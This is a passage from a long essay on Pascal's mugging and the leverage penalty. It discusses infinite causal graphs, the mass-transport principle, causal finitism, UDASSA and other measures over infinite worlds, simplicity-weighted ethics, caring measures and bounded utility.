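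The best answer to a vague doubt about the penalty is that if your probabilities could be wrong in any direction, you have no reason to think they are wrong in the stranger's favour. But some doubts do favour the stranger. The self-indication assumption makes it more likely that you have the leverage in a world of labelled beings, and so does a reference class without pigs. Serious people hold these views, so it is hard to justify giving them a probability as low as one in 10<sup>10</sup>, let alone 10<sup>30</sup>/3↑↑↑3.

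If we doubt the payoff's value instead of its probability, we still have to estimate how likely it is to have that value. One commenter pointed out that most of the 3↑↑↑3 people would be duplicates, because so few different human brains are possible, and wasn't sure that duplicates mattered as much as distinct people. Another, speaking for the mugger, asked whether the probability that they do matter as much was really on the order of 1/3↑↑↑3.

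Shulman also asked why an agent with the certainty that the penalty requires wouldn't commit in advance to treating every future miracle as a hallucination. Such an agent would think hallucinations or false sensor readings far more likely than a real Matrix Lord. But an agent that made this commitment could not reconsider its prior if the sky opened, and Yudkowsky wanted to keep that ability.

### Simple positions and mistaken dreamers

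The penalty would be easier to trust if it followed from a principle we already had reason to accept. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* thought it sounded much like counting the complexity of your location as part of the hypothesis's complexity. Picking out one node among N takes about log<sub>2</sub> N bits, and halving the probability for each bit gives 1/N, the leverage penalty.

But this holds only for a typical node. You need 20 bits to pick out an arbitrary person from a row of 1,048,576, but "the first one" is much shorter, and it stays as short if the row has 3↑↑↑3 people. The nodes with the most leverage tend to be easy to describe, since they come first or have the most arrows leaving them. A preference for simplicity could therefore give you perhaps a one in a thousand chance of being the node that decides everything, whereas the leverage penalty gives you a chance of 1/3↑↑↑3.

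This question came up again in a later dispute over whether value can be unbounded. Both sides agreed that a simplicity prior doesn't contain a leverage penalty. One side hoped that a better theory of how reasoners find themselves in the world would produce one, because you should be suspicious of any claim that so much depends on you until you have a convincing account of how the universe became so large and how you came to be in that position. The other side replied that a universe with 3↑↑↑3 people seems only about 2<sup>1000</sup> times less likely than ours, and that it would be very surprising to learn that everyone must give it a probability of 1/3↑↑↑3 or less.

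That reply is convincing against a rule that makes large worlds improbable, but Hanson's penalty applies only to your position in them. Another objection, close to Mennen's point about copies, does apply to Hanson's penalty. If 3↑↑↑3 people are deciding what to have for lunch, and their decisions are correlated with yours, then even choosing a sandwich has enormous stakes, although nobody has special leverage over the others.

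The same side of the dispute offered a way to refuse the stranger without a strong leverage penalty. The kind of reasoning that leads some people to believe that 10<sup>100</sup> future people depend on a few pivotal events can also lead you to believe it about 3↑↑↑3. In a world that large, a great many people will probably reach this belief by mistake. Some will be wrong about the event, and others will be right about it but wrong to think they have a part in it. These mistaken people also lose something by acting on their belief, and larger worlds contain more of them.

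Suppose that one person in 1,000 in a world of N people wrongly believes that five dollars will save everyone else. If $5,000 would save a life elsewhere, each payment gives up a thousandth of a life, and a policy of paying gives up N/1,000,000 lives in all. Let p be the probability that the world also contains one person who really can save the others. The policy then saves about pN lives on average, so it is worthwhile only if p is greater than one in a million, whatever the size of N. You would refuse the stranger in the alley, but good evidence of a kind that mistaken dreamers usually lack could change your mind.

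The argument works only if the number of dreamers grows in proportion to the value at stake. That is plausible if the value consists of people who, like us, wonder about their place in history. But the beings in Shulman's world can read their labels, and Vassar's pigs have no theories about the future. In such worlds, 3↑↑↑3 lives could be at stake while hardly anyone wrongly believes they decide the fate of those lives.

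## What changes when the graph has infinitely many nodes

The counting argument behind the leverage penalty divides the number of nodes with great leverage by the total number of nodes. If a graph has infinitely many nodes, there is no definite number to divide by. Yudkowsky suspected that the problem might be infinity itself rather than the penalty. Whether he is right depends on where the infinity is, because infinitely many effects and infinitely many causes lead to different problems.

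### Many finite worlds and one infinite world

The leverage penalty still works with infinitely many possible graphs, as long as each graph is finite. For example, you could assign a probability of 1/2 to a graph of 10 nodes, 1/4 to a graph of 100, 1/8 to a graph of 1,000, and so on. Together these graphs have infinitely many nodes, but every node belongs to a finite graph, so the bound of k/X still holds.

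You can't pick a node at random from a single infinite graph with equal chances, because the probabilities have to add up to one. If every node had the same probability above zero, the total would exceed one after enough nodes. At one in a googol each, for example, the first two googol nodes would already total 2. If every node had a probability of zero, the total would be zero. Yudkowsky's bound in *Pascal's Muggle* is about "a randomly selected causal node", and that phrase has no clear meaning in an infinite graph. Unequal probabilities can add up to one, but then some nodes count for more than others.

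Even if you avoid probabilities and just ask what fraction of the nodes have great leverage, the answer depends on the order in which you count them. In a graph of infinitely many separate groups, each with one decider and 999 dependants, one node in 1,000 is a decider if you count group by group. But you could also alternate between deciders and dependants without ever running out of either, and then half the nodes you counted would be deciders. The total value of infinitely many happy and miserable lives depends on the order of counting for the same reason.

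Some theories of probability drop the rule that the probabilities of infinitely many separate possibilities must add up to the probability of the whole. Every node can then have probability zero while all of them together have probability one. This allows every node to be equally likely, but it doesn't determine how likely you are to be a decider, because any probability from 0 to 1 is consistent with giving each node zero.

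### A tree in which everyone has leverage 1,000

Consider a tree that starts with one node. Every node settles the fate of its 1,000 children, and only its parent settles its own fate. If you cut the tree off after three generations of children, it has

1 + 1,000 + 1,000,000 + 1,000,000,000 = 1,001,001,001 nodes.

Only the 1,001,001 nodes above the bottom level have children, or about one node in a thousand. At most one node settles each fate, so k is 1 and the bound on the fraction of nodes with a leverage of 1,000 is 1/1,000. The tree comes as close to this bound as it can. Cutting the tree off at a deeper level changes almost nothing, because about 99.9 per cent of the nodes are always on the bottom level.

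If you don't cut the tree, it has no bottom level, so every node has a leverage of 1,000 and the fraction is 1 instead of 1/1,000. You still can't pick a node at random, but that doesn't matter here because every node would give the same answer. The double count relies on the total number of arrows leaving nodes being equal to the total number arriving. It fails in the uncut tree because both totals are infinite, so 1,000 arrows can leave each node and at most one can arrive without contradiction.

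If every node pays its parent one dollar, every node receives $1,000 and pays out at most $1, so everyone is at least $999 richer although nobody has printed any money. In a finite tree, the nodes at the bottom level would each pay $1 and receive nothing. *Two comments on balls in vertex transitive graphs* (2018) describes a similar scheme on an infinite tree with two children per node, where passing mass to the parent doubles the mass at every node. The rule involves only a node and its immediate neighbours, so examining them would not reveal that no losses elsewhere offset the gains.

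The stranger can exploit this without promising an infinite payoff. Suppose he says he runs an endless tree of simulations, in which every person gets one chance to save 3↑↑↑3 others, each of whom will later get the same chance. If he is telling the truth, you are in the same position as everyone else in the tree, so there is no reason to divide the prior by 3↑↑↑3. Only the complexity penalty remains, and it is far too small to offset 3↑↑↑3 lives.

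Very deep finite trees resemble two different infinite graphs. *The Canopy Graph and Level Statistics for Random Operators on Trees* explains that they look more and more like the uncut tree when seen from the top, but like the canopy tree when seen from a randomly chosen node. The canopy tree has a bottom level and goes up forever. This complicates a reply that a defender of the penalty might make, that an infinite tree should behave like a very deep finite one, where leverage is rare.

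With 1,000 children per parent, you have a 99.9 per cent chance of being on the bottom level of the canopy tree. You have a 0.0999 per cent chance of being one level up, and each further level is a thousand times less likely than the one below it. The chance of having any children is therefore 1 in 1,000, and your expected leverage is exactly 1. The penalty still works even though the graph is infinite. *Records of stationary processes and unimodular graphs* (2023) shows that if you start at a random node of the canopy tree and keep moving from child to parent, your surroundings come to look like an uncut tree. A random node is almost never high enough for its surroundings to look like that.

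You could therefore keep the penalty by adding an assumption about which worlds are possible, namely that any infinite world must look like a large finite one seen from a random node. But the stranger's endless tree is just as easy to describe as the canopy tree, so its complexity is no reason to exclude it.

### A hub with endless dependants

The uncut tree makes great leverage common. A different problem arises if one node, the hub, settles the fates of infinitely many others.

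In a finite graph with one hub and N dependants, your chance of being the hub is 1/(N + 1), and the hub's leverage is N. Your expected leverage is therefore N/(N + 1), which approaches 1 as N grows. If N is infinite, the penalty reduces your chance of being the hub to zero, so your expected leverage is zero times infinity, which has no definite value. Taking the limit of the finite graphs would give 1, while probability theory usually treats such a product as 0.

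A prior of zero also makes evidence useless, because no likelihood ratio can raise it. An agent with a prior of 1/3↑↑↑3 could at least pay the mugger after seeing the sky open. But when the payoff is infinite, any prior above zero makes the expected value infinite, as in Pascal's Wager.

The hub doesn't need to be directly connected to every node that depends on it. For example, if the man with the spaceship said that the universe will last forever, the few decisions before the launch would determine what happens in an endless chain of years.

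### When the balance survives

If an infinite graph satisfies the mass-transport principle, it keeps the balance that makes the double count work. Aldous and Lyons present this principle for random networks in *Processes on Unimodular Random Networks*.

Suppose each node x in a finite graph sends mass f(x, y) to each node y. The total mass sent equals the total mass received, so for a node chosen uniformly at random, the expected mass sent equals the expected mass received.

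An infinite graph has no uniform choice, so Aldous and Lyons describe the graph from the point of view of one node, called the root. You no longer ask how likely you are to be node number 7. You ask how likely it is that the graph looks a certain way from where you are. The rule for sending mass may depend only on the shape of the graph as seen from the sender and the receiver, not on the names of the nodes. A set of probabilities for the possible views is called unimodular if, for every such rule,

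expected mass sent by the root = expected mass received by the root.

Aldous and Lyons say that, in this precise sense, the root is "equally likely" to be any node. The condition also holds for any infinite graph, such as the canopy tree, that is a limit of finite graphs seen from uniformly chosen nodes.

Aldous and Lyons do not discuss decisions, so the application to leverage is a reconstruction. Let each node send one unit of mass to every node whose fate it settles. The mass a node sends is its leverage, and the mass it receives is the number of nodes that settle its fate, which is at most k. If the principle holds, your expected leverage is also at most k. Your chance of having leverage of X or more is then at most k/X, since a greater chance would push the average above k. This is the same bound as before, but the proof no longer uses the number of nodes.

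The principle also resolves the question about the groups of 1,000. Let p be your chance of being a decider. A decider sends 999 units and receives none, while a dependant receives one unit and sends none, so you expect to send 999p units and receive 1 − p. These are equal only if p is 1/1,000. Counting deciders and dependants alternately gives p = 1/2, which violates the principle.

The uncut tree fails the principle whatever probabilities you choose, because every node sends 1,000 units and receives at most one. *Percolation on nonunimodular transitive graphs* (Timár, 2006) gives a smaller example, an infinite family tree with two children per node and extra links between grandparents and grandchildren. If every node sends one unit to each child, it sends two and receives one. More generally, *Eternal Family Trees and Dynamics on Unimodular Random Graphs* (2016) proves that when an infinite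 family tree satisfies the principle, the average number of children is exactly one and every node has a parent. An infinite tree that begins with a single decision therefore cannot satisfy it. Neither can the endless voyage, because a chain is a tree with one child per node.

Timár also states a weighted version of the principle that holds even where the ordinary one fails. In a tree where every node has a parent and 1,000 children, the weighted version gives a parent 1,000 times the weight of a child. The one unit a node receives from its parent then counts as 1,000, which equals the amount the node sends. But this doesn't help the penalty, because every node still has a leverage of 1,000.

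No probability of being the infinite hub makes the amounts you expect to send and receive equal either. If that probability is p, you expect to receive 1 − p units. For any p above zero, you expect to send infinitely many. If p is zero, you send nothing but still receive one unit. The survey *Phase Transitions on Nonamenable Graphs* similarly notes that where the principle holds and each node has only one unit to send, no node can receive infinite mass. A hub that collected one unit from each of its infinitely many dependants would break this rule.

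An infinite world can still satisfy the principle if effects don't multiply too quickly. An example is an endless version of the Matrix Lord's series of simulations, with no first or last run. Each run contains one offer, which would keep dust out of one eye in each of the next 1,000 runs. In any block of a million consecutive runs, the offers concern a billion specks, and only 500,500 of these, about 0.05 per cent, fall after the end of the block. The arrows that leave the block therefore hardly affect the count, and their share shrinks as the block gets longer. In the first four levels of the uncut tree, by contrast, 99.9 per cent of the arrows lead out of the block.

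A graph is amenable if it has larger and larger pieces whose boundaries become a negligible fraction of each piece. Aldous and Lyons report that an amenable graph with only finitely many kinds of position is always unimodular. So the penalty can still hold in an infinite world where each decision affects only what is nearby, even if "nearby" includes an enormous number of people. It fails if each generation's decisions settle the fates of a larger next generation, and this continues forever. If the series of simulations has a first run, no choice of position is strictly unimodular, but the proportion of people with an offer is still almost the same in every long block.

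The principle gives a condition under which the bound holds, but no reason to believe that our world meets it. Someone who assigned probability only to unimodular worlds could reject the stranger's endless tree, but they would be choosing their prior to get the conclusion they wanted, which was the original objection to convenient priors.

### Whether the causal model still gives an answer

Leverage also depends on facts about what would happen if you paid and what would happen if you refused. The standard way to represent such facts is a structural-equations model, in which each variable has an equation that determines its value from the values of its causes. To represent an action, you replace one variable's equation with your chosen value and solve the equations again. Halpern and Peters (2021) explain in *Reasoning About Causal Models With Infinitely Many Variables* that the standard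 models allow only finitely many variables. With finitely many variables, equations without loops always have exactly one solution.

With infinitely many variables, a causal model's equations may have more than one solution. *Causal Modeling With Infinitely Many Variables* (Peters and Halpern, 2021) gives the equations X<sub>1</sub> = X<sub>2</sub>, X<sub>2</sub> = X<sub>3</sub> and so on, where every variable is 0 or 1. For example, X<sub>1</sub> could be today's state of a lamp that has existed forever and is always in the same state as the day before, X<sub>2</sub> its state yesterday, and so on into the past. There are no loops, but there are two solutions, one where the lamp has always been on and one where it has always been off. If there had been a first day, setting the lamp that day would have fixed its state on every later day.

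Other equations have no solution. Suppose there was no first night, and a guard turns the lamp on for a night if and only if it was off on every earlier night. With the variables listed backward in time, each is 1 if all the later ones in the list are 0, and 0 otherwise.

1. Suppose the lamp was on one night. Then it was off on every earlier night.
2. On the night before that one, the guard would also have found that the lamp had been off on every earlier night, and would have turned it on. This contradicts step 1, so the lamp has never been on.
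3. But if it has never been on, the guard should turn it on tonight, which is also a contradiction.

If the number of nights is finite, the guard lights the lamp on the first night, because there are no earlier nights, and leaves it off from then on. Adding more nights at the beginning moves the one lit night further into the past. If there is no first night, there is no night on which the guard could have lit the lamp. As with the tree, the infinite case can fail even when every finite case works.

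The two failures affect leverage differently. If you switch on the copying lamp today, it will be on tomorrow and every day after that. Its earlier history remains undetermined, but your leverage over the future is still clear. If you switch on the guard's lamp tonight, the equations for all the earlier nights still contradict each other. The model has no outcome whether you act or not, so there is nothing to compare and your leverage is undefined.

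Peters and Halpern trace the difficulty to chains of causes that you can follow back forever. A model with no such chains is called well-founded, and it has exactly one outcome for every action. Having no loops and finitely many ancestors for every node is enough to make a model well-founded. You can then work out the state of any node by solving the equations for its ancestors in order, without considering the rest of the graph.

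The tree with a first node passes this test. A node three generations down has three ancestors, and the infinitely many nodes elsewhere don't affect it. A dependant of the infinite hub has one ancestor. In both graphs, what each decision would do is well defined, however many effects it has. The leverage penalty still fails in both because there is no fair way to choose a position.

An infinite family tree cannot meet both requirements. The mass-transport principle requires every node to have a parent, so every ancestry goes back forever, but in a well-founded model every ancestry has a beginning. The copying lamp meets the first requirement, since each day determines one day and is determined by one, but its equations have two solutions. A world can meet both requirements if it has infinitely many starting points, like the world of separate groups of 1,000.

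Continuous time raises the same problem within a single second. There is another moment between any cause and its effect, so you can follow causes back forever without reaching a first one. Peters and Halpern therefore propose generalised models, which directly list the outcomes of each possible action. For a physical system, you can get those outcomes by solving differential equations from a starting state. However, you can no longer describe such a model with a graph of arrows. Peters and Halpern accept this loss, but it is a serious problem for the leverage penalty, which counts nodes and arrows. Dividing time into short steps would bring the graph back, but someone would have to choose the step length and check that the choice doesn't affect the results.

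An event with infinitely many causes is a further problem, even when the model has exactly one outcome. *Causes and Explanations* considers an event that happens only if infinitely many variables are 1. For example, suppose infinitely many people each have a button, a bell rings only if infinitely many of them press, and all of them do. No individual has any leverage over the bell, although together they determine whether it rings. No finite group caused it to ring, because it would have rung without them. No infinite group counts as the cause either, because the rest would still be enough if you left out one member, and the paper's definition doesn't allow a cause to have unnecessary parts. Nothing therefore counts as the cause, and the paper suggests changing the definition.

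### Forbidding infinitely many causes

If infinity itself is the problem, there should be a principled reason to exclude the infinite graphs that cause trouble. Alexander Pruss (2025) defends causal finitism, the view that nothing can have infinitely many things causally prior to it. He divides it into two claims. The first rules out chains of causes that go back forever, like the nightly history of the lamp, and the second rules out infinitely many causes cooperating to produce one effect, like the people with the buttons.

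On his blog, Pruss gives several arguments for the view. One concerns a chain of causes that goes back endlessly into the past, with its members numbered in order. Every even-numbered member has an odd-numbered cause, and every odd-numbered member has an even-numbered one. If the even-numbered members together make up one object and the odd-numbered members another, then part of each object causes the other, which Pruss considers impossible. A defender of endless chains could reply that this is harmless, because no member causes itself and each has an earlier cause.

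Another argument uses a game that resembles the conflict between choosing for yourself and choosing for every copy of you. Infinitely many people each roll a fair die and must guess whether it shows a six, getting a cookie if they are right and an electric shock if they are wrong. Before the game, an angel sorts all possible infinite sequences of rolls into families, putting two sequences in the same family if they differ in only finitely many places, and picks one representative from each family. After the rolls, the angel looks at all the dice and announces the representative of the actual sequence's family.

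Changing a single roll wouldn't change the family, so the announced representative gives a player no information about their own die. Each player should therefore guess "not six", which is right five times out of six. But the representative differs from the actual rolls in only finitely many places. If everyone uses the representative's entry for their own die as their guess, only finitely many people get a shock. If everyone guesses "not six", infinitely many people almost certainly will. The best guess for each player is therefore worse for the group, even though no player's guess affects anyone else. Pruss treats this paradox as evidence for causal finitism, which rules out the game because the angel's announcement would depend on infinitely many dice.

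According to Pruss, most of the difficulty in accepting the view comes from its ban on endless chains, which requires either that time comes in discrete steps or that we reinterpret the causes in physics as discrete. The ban on infinite cooperation is easier to accept and removes many paradoxes. He now thinks someone could reasonably accept the first ban without the second, but that having both makes the theory more unified.

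Causal finitism gives a mixed result as a test of Yudkowsky's suggestion. It excludes the lamp with two histories, the guard with no history, the bell that nobody caused and the angel's game. Infinity does seem to be at fault in these cases, because the story doesn't determine what happens or who made it happen. But causal finitism allows infinitely many effects, so it permits the endless tree, the hub and the eternal voyage, and the leverage penalty fails in all three. It also excludes every infinite family tree that satisfies the mass-transport principle, since those are the trees without a first node.

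Rescuing the penalty would require forbidding infinitely many effects as well. Pruss mentions a stronger view, on which there can only ever be finitely many things, but the paradoxes support it much less. They arise when an outcome depends on infinitely many earlier events, which never happens in the endless tree. An infinite future is also hard to dismiss, and Pruss notes that there is some scientific reason to expect one.

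Even a good argument against infinitely many effects would have to be certain to keep the expected value of your choice finite. If it left any chance above zero that you are a hub with infinitely many happy lives depending on you, the expected value would still be infinite.

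## Giving infinitely many nodes a finite total weight

Infinitely many nodes can have chances that add up to one only if the chances are unequal. *Pascal's Muggle* mentions a fix of this kind in a parenthesis. The fix extends Yudkowsky's combined prior, in which the length of each world's program sets a fixed amount of reality to be divided among that world's nodes. He called this "magical reality fluid". He chose a silly name because he was confused about what it would mean for one thing to be more real than another and didn't want to mistake the name for an explanation.

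He saw two alternatives for infinite worlds. Either only programs with finitely many nodes exist, or some measure divides a finite amount of reality among infinitely many nodes and gives every moment of experience a definite share. The first alternative excludes the endless tree, the hub and the eternal voyage, but only because they cause trouble. The second requires a node measure, which is a set of weights that adds up to one even over infinitely many nodes.

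Yudkowsky thought quantum mechanics made the idea a little more plausible. When a quantum state divides into branches, they share its total weight, so perhaps the rest of reality works that way too. One commenter asked why a decision theory should be allowed to restrict which physical worlds are possible. Yudkowsky replied that the only restriction was that sums converge, and that reality might plausibly have to meet it as well.

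### The endless tree with weights on it

In the tree where every node determines what happens to 1,000 children, you could give depth d a total weight of 2<sup>−(d+1)</sup> and divide it equally among the nodes at that depth.

| Depth | Nodes | Weight of the level | Weight of each node |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 1/4 | 1/4,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 1/8 | 1/8,000,000 |
| 3 | 1,000,000,000 | 1/16 | 1/16,000,000,000 |

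The weights of all the levels add up to one. A node at depth 1 weighs 1/4,000, and its 1,000 children together weigh 1,000/8,000,000, or 1/8,000, which is half as much. The ratio is the same at every depth, because each level has half the total weight of the one above and 1,000 times as many nodes. A node's grandchildren together weigh a quarter of what it does, its great-grandchildren an eighth, and so on. These fractions add up to one, so even a decision that determined what happened to all its descendants would affect a total weight no greater than its own.

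The same method restores the double count in any infinite graph. The following argument is a reconstruction. A node's weighted leverage is the total weight of the nodes whose fates it settles, divided by its own weight. As before, we assume that at most k nodes settle any one fate.

1. Pick a node at random, using the weights as chances. Each node contributes its chance multiplied by its weighted leverage to the expected value. Its own weight cancels out, which leaves the weight of its dependants.
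2. Add up these contributions. The sum includes each node's weight once for every node that settles its fate, so at most k times.
3. The weights of all the nodes add up to one, so the expected weighted leverage is at most k. The chance of a weighted leverage of X or more is therefore at most k/X.

This is the original bound, and it now covers the infinite hub. If the hub has a weight of one millionth, its dependants share the other 999,999 millionths, so its weighted leverage is 999,999 and your chance of being the hub is one in a million.

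### The ceiling on value

The bound limits how much weight you can expect to settle. It limits what the stranger can offer only if you also count value by weight, so that a happy century at a node of weight 1/4,000 adds 1/4,000 of a happy century to the total.

If no node can hold more than v units of value, the weighted total for a world is an average of numbers that are all at most v, so it is also at most v. If a node's value can also be negative, but never below −v, no decision can change the total by more than 2v. Averaging over possible worlds keeps the same limits, so the expected value always converges, and adding arrows to the offer doesn't help the stranger. But this is another form of bounded utility, with the bound in the weights instead of the utility function. Either way, a person who thinks that twice as many happy lives are always twice as good has to give up that view.

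Suppose you instead use the weights only as probabilities of where you are, and count every life equally. Then, whatever the weights are, your expected leverage is still 1,000 in the tree, 3↑↑↑3 in the stranger's version of it, and infinite in a world with an infinite hub, so the divergence returns.

Counting by weight makes people lower down count for much less. With the weights in the table, the first person counts as much as eight billion of their great-grandchildren. The top seven levels hold more than 99 per cent of the total weight, and the infinitely many people below them share the rest. Weights that shrink more slowly would move this boundary but couldn't remove it, because if infinitely many weights add up to one, some finite group of nodes always has at least 99 per cent of the total. On the eternal voyage, halving the weights every year means caring half as much about each year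 as about the year before.

### The choice of order and language

The graph doesn't determine which weights are right. In the world of separate groups, each with one decider and 999 dependants, you could list the nodes group by group and give them weights of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. Your chance of being a decider is then slightly over 1/2 if the decider comes first in each group, but about 1 in 10<sup>301</sup> if the decider comes last.

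Basing the weights on program length makes them less arbitrary, but a program's length depends on the programming language. A commenter on *Pascal’s Muggle* asked why 12,345,346,437,682,315,436 couldn't be one of the numbers a computation starts from, which would make the number very simple. The reply was that it could, but that description lengths in any two languages differ by at most a fixed amount, roughly the length of a program that translates one language into the other. That amount can be as large as you like if you invent the language after choosing the number, since you can define a command that prints it. Another commenter thought there were at most about a million reasonable languages to choose from.

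A fixed limit is good enough for predictions, because evidence eventually outweighs any finite difference in the priors. It is less reassuring for weights that determine how much people count. If a person's description is 100 bits longer in one language than in another, that person's weight is smaller by a factor of about 10<sup>30</sup>, and no observation can show which weight is right.

### An equal share for every step

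One commenter on the post made Yudkowsky's proposal precise with an idea from Leonid Levin's universal search, a method that runs all possible programs side by side. In this version, a single computer runs every program and restarts each one when it finishes. A program that is L bits long gets 2<sup>−L</sup> of the computer's time, so if it takes t steps to finish, each step gets 2<sup>−L</sup>/t. If n of those steps belong to observers with your evidence, the probability that you live in that program's world is proportional to 2<sup>−L</sup> × n/t.

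Only the density of observers like you therefore matters, not the size of the world, because doubling the world doubles both n and t. The commenter counted this as an advantage over rules that favour enormous universes just because they contain more people. But a program that never finishes has no finite t, so each of its steps gets a share of zero. The equal share is thus a version of Yudkowsky's first alternative, and gives no usable weight to a node in an endless tree.

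The commenter also found several odd results in finite worlds. A giant observer, whose mind takes more steps to run, counts for more than a small one. The rule also favours dense worlds too heavily. Our universe is mostly empty space, while a world made of "computronium", matter arranged entirely for computing, could spend most of its steps simulating people like you. If one step in 10<sup>30</sup> simulates such people in our universe and one in ten does in the dense world, the dense world's program would have to be about 96 bits longer than ours for you to consider the two equally likely. People like us would also take up a large share of the steps in a world where civilisations last a long time but some guardian keeps returning them to the Stone Age, since many generations would then see what we see. The commenter thought such a world very unlikely beforehand, but the rule greatly raises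 its probability.

### A share for being easy to find

The most discussed alternative is UDASSA, short for "universal distribution plus absolute self-selection assumption". According to Issa Rice's wiki article *UDASSA*, Wei Dai first proposed it on the everything-list, a mailing list about the idea that all possible worlds exist. Paul Christiano seems to have reinvented it in 2011. By then Dai had given it up for updateless decision theory, in which an agent chooses a policy without first working out who or where it is.

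Hal Finney described the theory to the mailing list in *UD + ASSA* (2005), and his *Summary of UDASSA* explains both halves. The universal distribution is defined by running random programs on a universal computer, one that can run any program. A pattern's weight is the chance that such a program produces it, which is roughly the prior that the complexity penalty would give it. Under the self-selection assumption, you regard your present moment of experience as a random pick from all such moments, and Finney uses the weights as the probabilities of picking each one. He suspected that most of the weight of a moment like yours comes from programs with two parts, one that generates a universe and one that finds you in it.

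The second part is what makes UDASSA differ from an equal share. Suppose a 50-bit program runs a world for 2<sup>60</sup> steps. An equal share gives every step 2<sup>−110</sup>. Under UDASSA, a typical step takes about 60 bits to find, so it gets about the same weight, but a step that takes only 20 bits to find gets 2<sup>−70</sup>, about a trillion times as much. UDASSA also works for endless worlds. In the endless tree, choosing one child out of 1,000 takes about ten bits, so a node's weight falls by a factor of about 1,000 with each generation, and by a little more because a greater depth takes more bits to state.

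The commenter who proposed the equal share thought that UDASSA handled some of these puzzles better, because it doesn't favour dense worlds full of simulations. It still gives some support to an early end of history, but less, since the program that locates you might specifically pick out biological observers who lived before advanced AI. According to LessWrong's short reference page *UDASSA*, the theory is universal in the sense that its predictions can be worse than a rival sampling rule's by at most a factor that depends on how complicated the rival is.

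Finney sums up the link between weights and experience as "You are more likely to be a high measure information object." He admits that this seems to suggest you might be a table or the number 3, so he restricts the comparison to things about as complex as we are. Choosing which things to compare is the old reference class problem, which the universal distribution doesn't solve. No one can calculate the weights exactly, either. Finney thought approximations were good enough, but it is hard to see how to approximate the shortest program that picks out a particular person.

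Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, called the theory flawed but a possible stepping stone to a more general account of rationality. The universal distribution contains only what a computer can produce. Dai worried that people would program it into an AI, which would then be unable to believe in anything non-computable, "no matter what evidence it might observe". A Muggle is similarly unable to believe in its own importance.

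### Rooms with numbers on the doors

You can also use these weights to judge how good a world is, instead of where you are likely to be. Joe Carlsmith's *On infinite ethics* calls this simplicity-weighted utilitarianism, and says that people discuss it in the San Francisco Bay Area but that he couldn't find it written up. He imagines an endless line of rooms, numbered in binary from 0, with one person in each. The two rooms with one-digit numbers weigh 1/4 each, the two with two-digit numbers 1/8 each, the four with three-digit numbers 1/32 each, and so on, with the total weight for each number of digits half the previous total. (Carlsmith gives the three-digit rooms 1/16 each, but then every further digit would add another 1/4 and the total would be infinite. His conclusions hold with the corrected weights.) If everyone has a welfare of 1, the world is worth 1.

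If the people in the first four rooms are happy, at +1, and the infinitely many others are miserable, at −1, the happy people add 3/4 and the miserable ones subtract only 1/4, so the world counts as good. One happy person in room 0 makes up for the misery of everyone from the fifth room onwards. The rule also gives bad results in finite worlds. If only four people exist, moving them from rooms 100–103 to rooms 0–3 makes the world much better, though none of them is any happier. The same problems would arise with less steep weights, though the figures would differ.

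Carlsmith also points out that the total can still be infinite if welfare grows as fast as the weights shrink. If each person's welfare is one divided by their room's weight, the total is 1 + 1 + 1 + …, as in the St Petersburg game. Making everyone a million times happier leaves it infinite, so the rule doesn't rank this as an improvement. He discussed with Christiano the reply that the weights belong to momentary experiences, and that a single moment can hold only so much pleasure, or becomes harder to specify as it holds more. Carlsmith considers this a dodge, because it rejects the example instead of dealing with it. The reply is plausible for brains like ours, but it makes the same assumption that the finite penalty needed to handle one enormously intense moment. The assumption is necessary because giving infinitely many nodes a finite total weight doesn't limit the value at any one of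 them.

### Weights as concern

Expected value multiplies a probability by a value, so dividing either by 3↑↑↑3 gives the same product. One commenter on *Pascal's Muggle* noted that the leverage penalty could therefore be a fact about what we value, that is, we might care less about each person when there are more people. Another described a view without reality fluid, in which everything in the multiverse exists but we don't or can't care about all of it equally. Weights interpreted this way are called a caring measure.

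A third commenter proposed a simple version, in which you divide the value of each life by the number of people in the world. If our world has seven billion people, one life here counts for 1/7,000,000,000, while saving everyone in the stranger's world counts for at most 1. At a probability of 10<sup>−15</sup>, the stranger's offer is worth about seven millionths of a life here, so you refuse. If the sky opens and you raise the probability to 1 in 1,000, the offer is worth seven million lives, so you pay. You can believe what you see because your prior was never as low as 1/3↑↑↑3. This is an advantage over the leverage penalty, under which you pay the stranger even though you are certain he is lying.

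It is less attractive as an account of what matters. Another commenter thought it would be "pretty weird" for the value of a human life to fall as the number of humans rises, and asked whether you would stop caring about people if you learned that the universe was larger than you had thought. You wouldn't stop entirely, since two lives in the same world would still count twice as much as one. But if you thought your world was equally likely to have 10<sup>10</sup> people or 10<sup>20</sup>, you would make nearly all your choices as if it had 10<sup>10</sup>, because each life would count ten billion times as much there. In an infinite world, each person's equal share would be zero, so you would have to care about some people more than others because of where they are, as with Carlsmith's rooms.

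### Adding everything up without weights

The 2026 LessWrong post *PSA* rejects both readings of the weights. It objects that a simplicity prior makes people matter more if they are easy to find and depends on an arbitrary choice of computer, while a caring measure makes probability, and perhaps existence itself, depend on our preferences. It proposes using no measure at all. To predict what you will see next, you would add up all the infinitely many occurrences of each possible observation and compare the totals. To choose an action, you would add up everything you care about. The philosopher Toby Ord's work with hyperreal numbers, in which infinity plus one is larger than infinity, inspired the proposal.

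The author admits that the result would depend on the order in which you add. In the endless tree, for example, going level by level gives 1,000 arrows per node if you count each arrow at the node it leaves, but slightly less than one if you count it at the node it reaches. A number system with many sizes of infinity can record both totals, but it doesn't determine which of them is your leverage.

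The proposal also gives no reason to think that you aren't a Boltzmann brain. UDASSA does, because most such brains would take an enormous number of bits to find. In the comments, a reader objected that counting can't replace probability even for a biased coin, because the two possible worlds have unequal chances. The author answered that you could use integrals as well as sums, and take the chances within a quantum universe from quantum mechanics. The reader found this a little unsatisfying, because UDASSA uses a single rule for both universes and the events inside them.

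The author hopes that simple worlds will turn up more often among all possible computations, so that the sum would produce something like a simplicity prior. Another reader doubted this. The author also suggests that the only principled order of addition may come from a universal computer, as in UDASSA. Someone would then have to choose the computer, and the post criticized UDASSA partly for requiring that choice.

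## Capping value or ignoring tiny probabilities

Counting lives by weight caps value indirectly. You can also cap value directly, without changing the weights or probabilities, so that each further life adds less once enough people are doing well.

### A ceiling of 100 billion lives

A utility function is bounded if it has a ceiling and a floor that no outcome can pass. Suppose the value of saving n lives is

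n × C/(n + C), where C is 100 billion.

When n is small, this is almost exactly n. Saving eight billion people counts as about 7.4 billion, saving 100 billion counts as 50 billion, and saving 3↑↑↑3 counts as just under 100 billion.

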